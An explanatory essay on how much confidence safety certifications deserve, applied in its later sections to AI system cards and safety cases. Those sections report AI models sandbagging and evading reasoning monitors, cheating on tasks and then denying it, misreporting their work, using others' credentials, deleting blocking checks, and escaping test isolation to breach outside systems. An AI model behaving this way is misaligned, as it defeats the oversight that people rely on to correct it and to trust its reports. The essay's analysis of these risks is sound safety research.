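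The hardest question is how to estimate p_nf. A false assurance rate is an obvious place to start. If 5% of similar certified products turned out to have a dangerous fault, p_nf is about 95%. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met a given group of requirements in the aviation software standard, and to estimate how many might ever fail because of a mistake those requirements should have prevented. They also suggested counting systems in use that have never failed that way. The certifiers' estimates could be too optimistic, and the counts would miss failures that nobody traced to such a mistake.

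*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows mathematically that the floor disappears after one failure, because the product must then have a fault. The method also requires the product and its use to stay the same, but a consumer self-driving car gets frequent updates. Bishop and colleagues don't expect much confidence that a system so complex, and so dependent on machine learning, has no faults. They suggest using confidence that its failure rate is below some tiny limit instead, which supports predictions over shorter periods.

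Evidence from an older version or another setting can still raise confidence in a system. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving system that has completed 200 scenarios without a failure in a new setting, which is probably easier than the old one. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in the system from 84% to about 90%, and adding more would raise it very little. The assumptions that connect the two settings limit how much the old record can contribute.

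The formula also assumes that uses are independent. A thousand short test flights with regular restarts, for example, would never have revealed the Boeing 787's generator fault, which appeared only after 248 days without a restart. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic". According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who doubts independence needs other evidence to rule out explanations like these restarts for a clean record.

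### When the argument for safety is wrong

Many new certificates come with a calculated risk, and the calculation may itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives that chance on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound,

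P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the claimed risk in a safety report is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the report's argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 10%. The possible flaw contributes 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, and the claimed risk contributes about one in a million. The total is about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possible flaw, so reducing the claimed risk to one in a trillion would change the total very little.

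Ord and colleagues estimated how often arguments are flawed from the share of scientific papers that journals retract. The raw retraction rate in a large medical database was about 6 in 100,000, but one analysis suggested it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. A safety report for a dangerous technology may be checked more carefully than an ordinary paper, but its argument may also be longer.

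An argument can fail in its theory, its model of the particular situation or its calculations. In 1954, an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The Therac-25's fault tree and the 737 MAX's hazard ratings were similar failures of the model.

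One of their examples was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York. Some people feared that it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An analysis that formed a key part of its safety report used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the claimed risk.

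The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon, but nobody would be alive to notice if they had destroyed the Earth. The accelerator ran for five years before two researchers corrected this. They estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that the accelerator was safe still held. The case is evidence that experts can rely on a flawed safety argument for years, and that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

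Ord and colleagues argued that almost any correction to a risk estimate of one in a billion would raise it, because there is hardly any room below that figure. They also argued that their rule would not forbid everything that nobody can prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but it has no plausible way of doing so, and not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. In their example, the rule raised a claimed risk of one in a billion to one in a million. They also applied the rule to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong, the estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original claim.

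The least certain part of the calculation is the risk if the argument is flawed. The example above put it at 10%, but if it were 1 in 10,000, the total risk would be about two in a million instead of one in a thousand. A reader with only the report's figures can't tell which value is right. The rule therefore shows that a tiny risk estimate is hard to trust, but not that the real risk is large.

Past certificates can help show how far to trust a new one. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of new airliner types have at most one accident in ten million flights and the other 10% have one in a hundred. Somebody boarding a new type, knowing nothing else, would then face a risk of up to about one in a thousand. Regulators have grounded 14% of types, which is close to Strigini's 10%. But an airliner that crashed once in a hundred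 flights would almost certainly crash within 1,000 test flights. The original 737 MAX crashed about four times per million flights. If all the grounded types had been that dangerous, and the rest as safe as the newest generation of jets, the average risk on a new type would be about 0.6 per million flights. That is more than a thousand times lower than the risk in Strigini's example, but about 15 times the recent rate for the newest jets.

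The comparison isn't quite fair, because Strigini was illustrating an upper limit for someone without any extra knowledge. But it does show that the answer depends heavily on how bad the failures were, as well as how many there were. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, recommend that companies and regulators study both. In their example, assessors are 99% sure that the risk per use is at most one in a billion, and sure that it is at most one in a thousand even if they are wrong. The resulting bound is one in 100,000, and proving a lower figure than one in a billion would not reduce it.

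Safe use is one of two things that do reduce it. In another of their examples, assessors who are 80% confident in a claim of one failure per 100,000 uses need about 1,000 uses without an accident before they can believe that the risk is below one in 10,000.

The other is a second argument that still holds if the main one fails. Strigini calls this a "backup" claim. Suppose the makers in his example were also 99% sure that the accident rate would be at most one in 10,000 even if the main claim were wrong. The passenger's risk would then fall from one in a thousand to about one in 50,000. The Therac-20's interlocks would have justified a backup claim like this, even by someone who knew nothing about the software.

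Ord and colleagues make the same point about arguments in general. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator near Geneva, gave three reasons why black holes created there would do no harm, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. These layered reasons are better grounds for trust than a single very small probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a co-author of the analysis spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure by itself.

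Both the arguments and the assessors have to be independent. In the starting case of the first table, 8% of certified products were unsafe. If a second assessor with the same error rates judged each product independently, the share of unsafe products among those that passed both would fall below 2%. If the second assessor followed the first, the share would stay at 8%.

Assigning a probability to a whole argument is harder than these examples suggest. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that methods for assigning probabilities to safety cases can produce implausible results.

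### Many certificates together

A small failure rate per certificate can mean a large chance of at least one failure in a set. If 4% of certificates are false assurances and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one false assurance among 20 certificates is 1 − 0.96^20, or 56%. That chance passes 50% at 17 certificates and reaches 87% at 50. With a 1% rate, the chance among 20 certificates is still 18%.

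Even a very good regulator will almost certainly issue a bad certificate if it issues hundreds of them, so one disaster in a long career isn't much evidence against it. But somebody who depends on 20 certified parts, and would be harmed if any one of them failed, should still want a failure rate far below 4%. To keep the chance of any failure under 5%, the rate for each part would have to be below about 0.26%.

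These figures change when failures share a cause, as they often do. Suppose all 20 certificates rely on the same assumption, which has a 4% chance of being wrong, and all 20 products are unsafe if it is. The chance of at least one false assurance is then only 4%, but if the assumption is wrong, all 20 assurances are false. The average number of false assurances is still 0.8. The faulty Infineon chip code was a mild example, since a single mistake undermined more than 100 certificates. The difference matters little to a person choosing one product, but a great deal to a hospital, airline or investor with hundreds of similar ones.

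### Which past cases to count

All of these calculations need a rate, and the difficulty of choosing which class to take it from is known as the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem affect all the main views of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, although people usually treat it as a defect of the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. Somebody who says "I am 95% confident in this drug" has still had to decide which facts about the drug should count. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replying to a claim that treating a patient's risk as a degree of belief avoids the problem.

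Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions at once. A regulator with thousands of approvals could check whether about 4% of the products it had called 4% risks failed, and improve its forecasts. This approach suits devices and drugs better than airliner types, of which there are only a few dozen. The tools still can't settle the right probability for a single product.

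When the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, regulators had grounded 4 of the 42 airliner types in the earlier list that had entered service by then, about 10%. They had grounded none of the three earlier versions of the 737, although a rudder fault had caused fatal accidents in two of them. An observer could have estimated the MAX's chance of being grounded at 10% or, less carefully, at zero. But no groundings among three types is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%, so the 737 record hardly contradicts the broader one.

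The observer could have combined the two. One simple way is to treat the broad rate as a small number of extra cases. If 10% counts as one grounding in ten types, adding the three 737 versions with no groundings makes one in 13, or about 8%. If it counts as ten groundings in 100 types, the answer stays near 10%. The broad rate deserves more weight where most narrow classes have had about the same rate in the past. As the narrow class grows, its own record should eventually outweigh the broad rate.

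The observer could then adjust for what was unusual about this aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that types that later proved unsafe were four times as likely as other types to have new software that could push the nose down by itself. (Nobody has measured this.) The odds of a grounding would rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. But if the observer's starting rate came only from aircraft with such software, this adjustment would count the same evidence twice.

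It also helps to estimate the three inputs to Bayes' rule from different classes of past cases. Boeing's record might have been a fair guide to the quality of its designs, while the FAA's record with delegated reviews might have been a better guide to how many bad designs got through. A single overall rate combines the two, so it is hard to tell how a change in either should affect the estimate.

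Someone who picks the class of past products after seeing the answer can get almost any failure rate they like, so it is better to write down the plausible classes first and calculate the estimate for each. If a decision is the same at 3% and at 10%, the choice between those estimates doesn't matter. If the decision changes, it depends on which past products the person deciding considers similar, and they should look for evidence about that before refining the estimates.

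## How closely would declaring an AI system aligned resemble these certifications?

No major AI developer appears to have declared a powerful system fully aligned as of December 2026. The closest statements are in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models to describe their tests and assess the risks. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI calls its new model "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. That could be true even if neither model were safe to trust, just as the second generation of jets could be safer than the Comet and still crash far more often than today's.

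### Who judges AI systems now

OpenAI judges its own models. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If a model's dangerous abilities reach the "High" level, OpenAI may release it only after safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the "Critical" level, the same rule also applies during development. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* contains such a judgement for three models that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

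GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can therefore no longer argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm, so its case for release rests on the model's good behaviour and the safeguards around it.

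Among governments, China comes closest to requiring approval before release. According to Levy and Perl, its 2023 measures require a security assessment of generative AI services that could influence public opinion. But these rules classify risk mainly by a service's capacity to shape political debate, so passing the assessment is weak evidence of alignment. In the EU and the United States, companies can sell a general-purpose model without a regulator's prior approval. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission test the most powerful models, appoint independent experts to test them, and require a developer to withdraw one. For uses the Act calls high-risk, such as hiring, Levy and Perl report that companies largely certify themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments,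 but it did not require an outside audit. Illinois and California have since begun to write rules for audits.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An external auditor would add some independence, but because the accord is voluntary, the auditor has no power to keep a model off the market.

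In a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice. It says its own standard may define catastrophic risk differently from the legal one. A model could therefore meet one standard and fail the other, so an outsider told that it had passed would need to ask which standard it met.

Some outside evaluators test AI models, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that most public safety data still comes from developers' own tests. One outside evaluator, the safety company Gray Swan, publishes its results and says it pays for this public testing itself. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contains reports on 78 model releases, and it keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Gray Swan isn't entirely separate from the industry,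 since it collaborated with OpenAI on tests of GPT-6 Astra and developed 12 new tests with Nvidia.

The tracker shows how much models differ. In 25 scenarios that offered an agent a chance to cheat on an ordinary task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A single base rate for "AI systems" would average over products whose cheating rates differ about eightyfold on this test.

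Outside evaluators also disagree with each other. OpenAI brought in several for its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), and the blogger thezvi compares their findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On biology, one firm found large improvements over the earlier model, another found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed. The simpler explanation is that the evaluators measured different things, but which explanation is right can't be determined from the published results.

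### The comparison, feature by feature

| | Who judges | Standard | How designs change | Evidence at approval | When failures show | Can the product respond to the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Regulator, relying heavily on the maker's engineers | Failure rates per flight hour | Mostly gradually | Record of similar designs | Days after a crash, though some faults take decades | No |
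| Drugs | Regulator | Benefits outweigh risks | Each active ingredient is new | Often fewer than 2,000 people | Often years later | No |
| Diesel cars before 2017 | Regulator, using tests the maker ran or paid for | Emission limits | Gradually | Laboratory tests | Years later | Some could |
| 2008 mortgage securities | Agency paid by the seller | A grade | New kind of product | Years without a national slump | When house prices fell | No |
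| AI systems, late 2026 | Developer, with some outside tests | Mostly words, such as "sufficiently minimize" | New models every few months | Earlier models and simulated tasks | Days for obvious faults, perhaps never for hidden ones | Increasingly |

AI is closest to the Therac-25 in how independently it is assessed. The Therac-25's maker assessed its own machine and then reassured the hospitals. The FAA also relies on manufacturers' engineers, but it chooses and oversees them and can refuse to certify the aircraft. This difference between AI and aircraft certification may shrink as AI audits become common.

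The lack of a measurable standard is harder to fix. Levy and Perl found that no major framework for AI regulation specifies acceptable risk in numbers or explains how to check it. They want regulators to set a limit, and would check a system against it by making many small random changes to its inputs and estimating how often it fails. For networks small enough to analyse exactly, this estimate came within one percentage point of the true failure rate. But those networks had about 300 neurons, and the method covers accidental errors, not deliberate attacks. It also measures whether a small disturbance changes an answer, which is a much simpler property than whether a system pursues its makers' aims.

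Small disturbances do matter, though. Levy and Perl cite a study in which minor changes in phrasing switched leading language models between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. An assessor who tested only one phrasing could pass a model that another would fail with an equally natural one.

AI designs also change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. If Downer is right that airliners became reliable because their makers changed little at a time, AI developers have much less of a track record to rely on. They still rely on it. OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol uses the same kind of reasoning as the FAA's assumption that a modified airliner will be about as safe as the original. That reasoning works if people know how safe the original was and the new model is similar enough, but OpenAI calls Astra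 a significant step up in ability.

AI systems accumulate experience in use far faster than aircraft, which is an advantage. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. If a particular kind of sabotage never appeared in those tasks, then by the rule of three it could still happen in up to one task in 18,000, or about 55 times a day in a system that does a million such tasks daily. A few weeks of real use could make that limit far lower, but only for sabotage that somebody would notice.

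The comparison is weakest on whether anyone would notice a failure. OpenAI's threat analysis, which thezvi quotes, describes a model that alters test code or gives researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Its work could look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, yet undermine the safety measures for later models. A faulty drug harms patients but doesn't corrupt the next drug's trial, whereas a model that did what OpenAI describes would also falsify the evidence behind the next certificate.

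### Models that recognise the test

AI models can now recognise tests without being programmed to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised an emissions test. The models often mention in their written reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation, and sometimes guess what the evaluator wants. This was rare in early 2025, but *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that some experimental models already did it about a fifth of the time. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same ability in Chinese models, so the problem isn't confined to one company's training methods.

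According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says its models get better at detecting evaluations with every generation, because stronger models more easily spot invented data or obstacles that seem designed to provoke them. A new model can recognize a test that its predecessor didn't, so a certifier can't keep using the same test and compare scores over the years.

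In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models at OpenAI treated warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, whereas the diesel cars did better in theirs. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and naming the wrong aim made it do worse. When told nothing about the test, some models apparently guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, which would be a reason to ignore a warning.

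That result is reassuring about those six models but somewhat alarming about the test. The test tasks only approximately matched real ones, but if a model's guess about the examiner's purpose can change its score this much, the score partly measures that guess.

An informal experiment on Anthropic's models suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated far less often, while the same line had barely affected the previous version. The work took a couple of days and compared the models on a single artificial task, so the result is a hint at most. A more useful detail than the percentages is that the model looked so honest at first that peralice suspected the graders of raising false alarms. On closer inspection, the graders were right,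 and the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

Similarly, Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models cheated on cyber tasks from the UK government's AI Security Institute and that most would not admit it when asked.

The worry for a certifier is that unsafe systems will pass more often. In the earlier example, makers who tuned their products to the test raised the false assurance rate from 8% to 21%, even though the candidates were no worse. Carmakers had to do the tuning themselves, but an honest AI developer could still end up with a tuned product.

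Europe's solution for cars was to test them on the road. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, proposes the nearest equivalent for AI, which is to take real, anonymised conversations with an earlier model and study how the new one behaves in them. This should give a better picture of ordinary use than invented test questions, but OpenAI warns that a model may notice it is being tested if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies.

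OpenAI also monitors models in real use and uses other AI agents to look for faults. Infobae reports that these auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), the agents' findings depend on how much computing power and access they get, so the results don't show how often such faults occur in normal use.

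### AI's own record so far

AI developers have already issued several assurances. The table lists some of the main releases that came with an explicit judgement, plus one model that its developer held back.

| Model | Developer's judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Fit to release after tests looked good | OpenAI withdrew it within days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Safe to release with stricter safeguards, adopted as a precaution | No known reversal |
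| GPT-5, August 2025 | Safe to release with safeguards for "High" biological risk, adopted as a precaution | No known reversal |
| GPT-5.6 models, 2026 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks | OpenAI judged the next model better aligned |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards for Critical cyber ability | OpenAI added caveats six days later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not good enough to release | OpenAI held it back |
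| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests | Too recent to tell |

The GPT-4o update, which made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, is the clearest case of false assurance. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its formal tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but that it had no release test for this fault. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, and the company released it anyway. Users noticed the problem almost at once, and OpenAI quickly withdrew the update. Public flattery is about the easiest kind of fault to catch, so the quick withdrawal is a poor guide to how long a hidden fault would last.

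The changes to the GPT-6 Astra card are milder. On 9 September, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It stated more plainly how little tests without failures can show, but did not reverse its decision. The FAA routinely gives a similar warning that a calculated probability is insufficient by itself.

Anthropic rated the risk from its models "very low" in one system card and "low" in a later one. The later card covered a more capable model, so the earlier rating may still have been right. Neither rating comes with a number, so a reader can't tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

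Developers sometimes refuse to release their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it described its own work to users. This is some evidence that the company's checks can stop a release. A single refusal doesn't show how many faulty models the checks miss, and unlike thalidomide, GPT-6.1 Astra was never sold elsewhere, so there is no record of its use to show whether OpenAI was right. OpenAI's account of the replacement was mixed. According to thezvi, the card says that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

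The most serious failures of 2026 happened in testing, not in released products. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In both cases, the assurance that failed was that the agents could not reach the outside world during the test. No system card had promised that these models were aligned.

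The table can't give a reliable failure rate, because it includes the GPT-4o update on account of its failure and leaves out many of OpenAI's less memorable updates. OpenAI withdrew one of the six releases in the table, or 17%, and with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 64%. Without the GPT-4o update, there are no withdrawals in five releases, which is compatible with a rate as high as 45%. If each of the 78 releases on Gray Swan's tracker counted as a certificate and developers had withdrawn one of them, the rate would be about 1%.

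More releases would narrow the range without making the number much more useful. The same few companies issued these assurances, often by the same methods, so the cases are far from independent. Developers replaced several of the models within months, so faults had less time to surface. Most importantly, the judgements concerned whether safeguards were adequate or whether a model was better than the last one. No one has yet declared a system fully aligned, so we can't calculate a failure rate for such declarations.

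### How much confidence a safety case can carry

A more formal declaration would probably take the form of a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes three arguments that a developer could make:

- The system lacks the ability to cause the harm.
- It has the ability, but outside controls prevent the harm.
- It has the ability, but people can trust it not to cause harm.

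A declaration of alignment is the third kind. The first kind is probably the easiest, and the paper works through an example of it, about whether a model could help criminals carry out cyberattacks.

The example is a fragment of a safety case, with seven parts that must all hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, an assessor needs to be 99.3% confident in each part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion is only 48%. A complete safety case would be much longer, and if it had 70 parts of this kind, the assessor would need about 99.93% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion.

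Few of the parts are likely to deserve such confidence, because many concern the future, such as what criminals will be able to do with the model. An assessor could justify 99.3% confidence on a question like "will this test miss a dangerous ability?" only with a long record of similar tests, and AI has no such record. Aviation partly avoids the problem because its standards specify how much checking is enough for each level of risk. No such standard exists for the most advanced AI, so each developer decides for itself when to stop checking.

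These numbers are somewhat too pessimistic to apply generally, because they depend on the assumptions that the parts are independent and that one failure defeats the whole argument. A backup claim of the kind Strigini proposes could support the conclusion even if one part failed. A developer can also make a weaker claim, such as "the chance of damage above a stated amount is below a stated percentage." An assessor can be more confident in that claim because it allows for some failures. But most people would take a declaration of alignment to mean something close to "this system will never cause serious harm," which is very hard to support.

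The paper also suggests a way to make the probabilities less arbitrary. Several language models act as a panel of experts, give estimates, and revise them after seeing each other's reasons. Anyone can rerun this procedure and compare the answers, which they can't do with a meeting of engineers. But the estimates can be consistent and still wrong, and when language models judge an argument about a language model, the same blind spots could affect both the argument and the judgment.

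A simpler recommendation is to hire outside critics whose only task is to find flaws in the argument, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. This might have helped with the Therac-25, where a critic could have asked why the fault tree left out programming errors.

### Whether the safeguards fail together

Because no single safeguard is reliable enough, developers use several together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring inside the company, and blocking and monitoring once customers have the model. These layers help less if the same cause can make several of them fail, as with the mortgages in a pool.

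Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together about once in ten billion times. But even a modest overlap in the causes of failure makes joint failure much more likely. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and half of those failures come from one shared cause, such as a model that conceals what it is doing. All three will fail together about 5% of the time, fifty times as often as independent safeguards would. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would not bring the figure below 5%.

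Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI systems and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In one, people rate the model's answers. In another, an AI system rates them using written rules, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

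- The model's abilities grow very large or jump suddenly.
- It learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- It behaves well in training but generalises badly to new situations.

Using all three together therefore adds little protection against those conditions.

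Other techniques fail in different ways. One has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and another reads and adjusts a model's internal representations. Dung and Mai judge that the two together would cover every condition except bad generalisation. But nobody seems to have tried debate in a leading model, so it is unclear whether the two would work together. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses in theory would make AI systems considerably less capable or more expensive, so companies have reason to avoid them.

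Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to bad generalisation, which also makes test results an unreliable guide to later behaviour. Training and testing may therefore share their main weakness.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests on argument, not experiments. It is also inconsistent about one technique, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. Their table marks this technique as safe from deception and from collusion between the systems, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Correcting the table would make the technique look much less promising, but it wouldn't affect the three techniques that companies find easiest to use.

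They also left out monitoring and testing, which OpenAI relies on heavily. Those layers may overlap too. One of OpenAI's monitors reads the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating and better at controlling what it writes. When OpenAI told the model to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. A model that concealed its aims could therefore pass the alignment tests and get past this monitor in the same way. OpenAI stresses that the model was following instructions and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, but he thinks monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch some attempts at sabotage.

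An isolated test environment is a different kind of protection because it doesn't depend on the model being honest. People still have to build it properly, which they had failed to do before the Hugging Face attack. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. Such isolation is the nearest thing in AI to the Therac-20's interlocks, which worked whatever the software did. But it can protect people only during training, since customers want models that can use the internet.

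## Does a low failure rate reassure when one failure could not be undone?

Suppose declarations of alignment were about as reliable as drug approvals, so that roughly 4% of them were false. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a false declaration would do, which a failure rate doesn't measure. Lexchin's 22 withdrawn drugs include troglitazone, which never went on sale in Canada, so its approval there hurt nobody. Yet it counts as one failure, the same as a drug that millions of people took.

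### Where the harm is concentrated

By accident rate, 2025 was a slightly better year for airlines than 2024, but many more people died. IATA counted 51 accidents, three fewer than in 2024, while deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. Forty-three of the 51 accidents killed nobody, and three crashes caused 353 of the deaths, or about 90%. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, counts differently but found a similar pattern. According to its *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, there were fewer fatal accidents than in 2024, but deaths rose from 296 to 387.

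Withdrawn drugs also differ widely in how often they were prescribed. *Unsafe Drugs Were Prescribed More Than One Hundred Million Times* (2016) covers 17 drugs that reached the US market and left it for safety reasons between 1993 and 2010. Doctors prescribed them at an estimated 112 million office visits. Nine of the drugs passed a million prescriptions each. The other eight therefore account for at most about 8 million visits, or about 7% of the total.

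Most of those patients probably came to no harm, but a small added risk can harm many people when enough of them take the drug. MDLinx's *10 dangerous drugs recalled by the FDA* reports that more than 20 million people took the painkiller Vioxx, and links it to nearly 28,000 heart attacks in the United States from 1999 to 2003. It also gives a rate of four heart attacks per 1,000 patients, which would mean 80,000 among 20 million people. The figures may cover different periods, but the gap shows how rough such estimates are.

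The expected harm from a certificate is the chance that it is false multiplied by the harm it would do if false. If a certifier is wrong 4% of the time and each mistake kills 100 people, the expected harm is four deaths per certificate. A second certifier that is wrong once in 10,000 times, but whose mistakes each kill 10 million people, has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths per certificate, although it is 400 times less likely to be wrong. It would also have a 61% chance of a perfect record over its first 5,000 certificates.

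In every case so far, there were people left who could prevent further harm. Merck took Vioxx off the market, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX. Some writers on AI think that wrongly declaring an AI system aligned might leave no one able to do the same.

### The argument that there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* explains that the warning covers any group, anywhere, that builds one with anything like current techniques.

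Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that engineers usually make something reliable by letting early versions fail and fixing them, which requires surviving the failures. A superintelligence with the wrong aims might be able to kill everyone, so developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to do so. But a weak system that reasons well will know that it is weak, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do with more power. Yudkowsky compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

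His examples come mostly from engineering and war. In 1982, NASA sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander that had worked on Mars for six years. The engineers wanted to protect its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. They had built the lander to accept corrections because nobody could go there and repair it, but after this mistake they could no longer send any.

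NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but those tests could not have reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

Yudkowsky thinks gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, since Mars Observer also travelled to Mars gradually. A comment on *A Non-Review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* likewise argues that however smoothly developers move from a time when people can learn from failures to a time when "failure kills the observer", they still have to apply lessons from the first period to the second.

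Yudkowsky picked these examples because they failed, so, like any list of disasters, they can't show how often such projects fail. He accepts that space probes succeed more often than not, and Viking 1 itself landed safely and worked for years. So a project with only one attempt isn't bound to fail. The examples support the narrower claim that skilled and careful people can lose a project they can't go back and fix.

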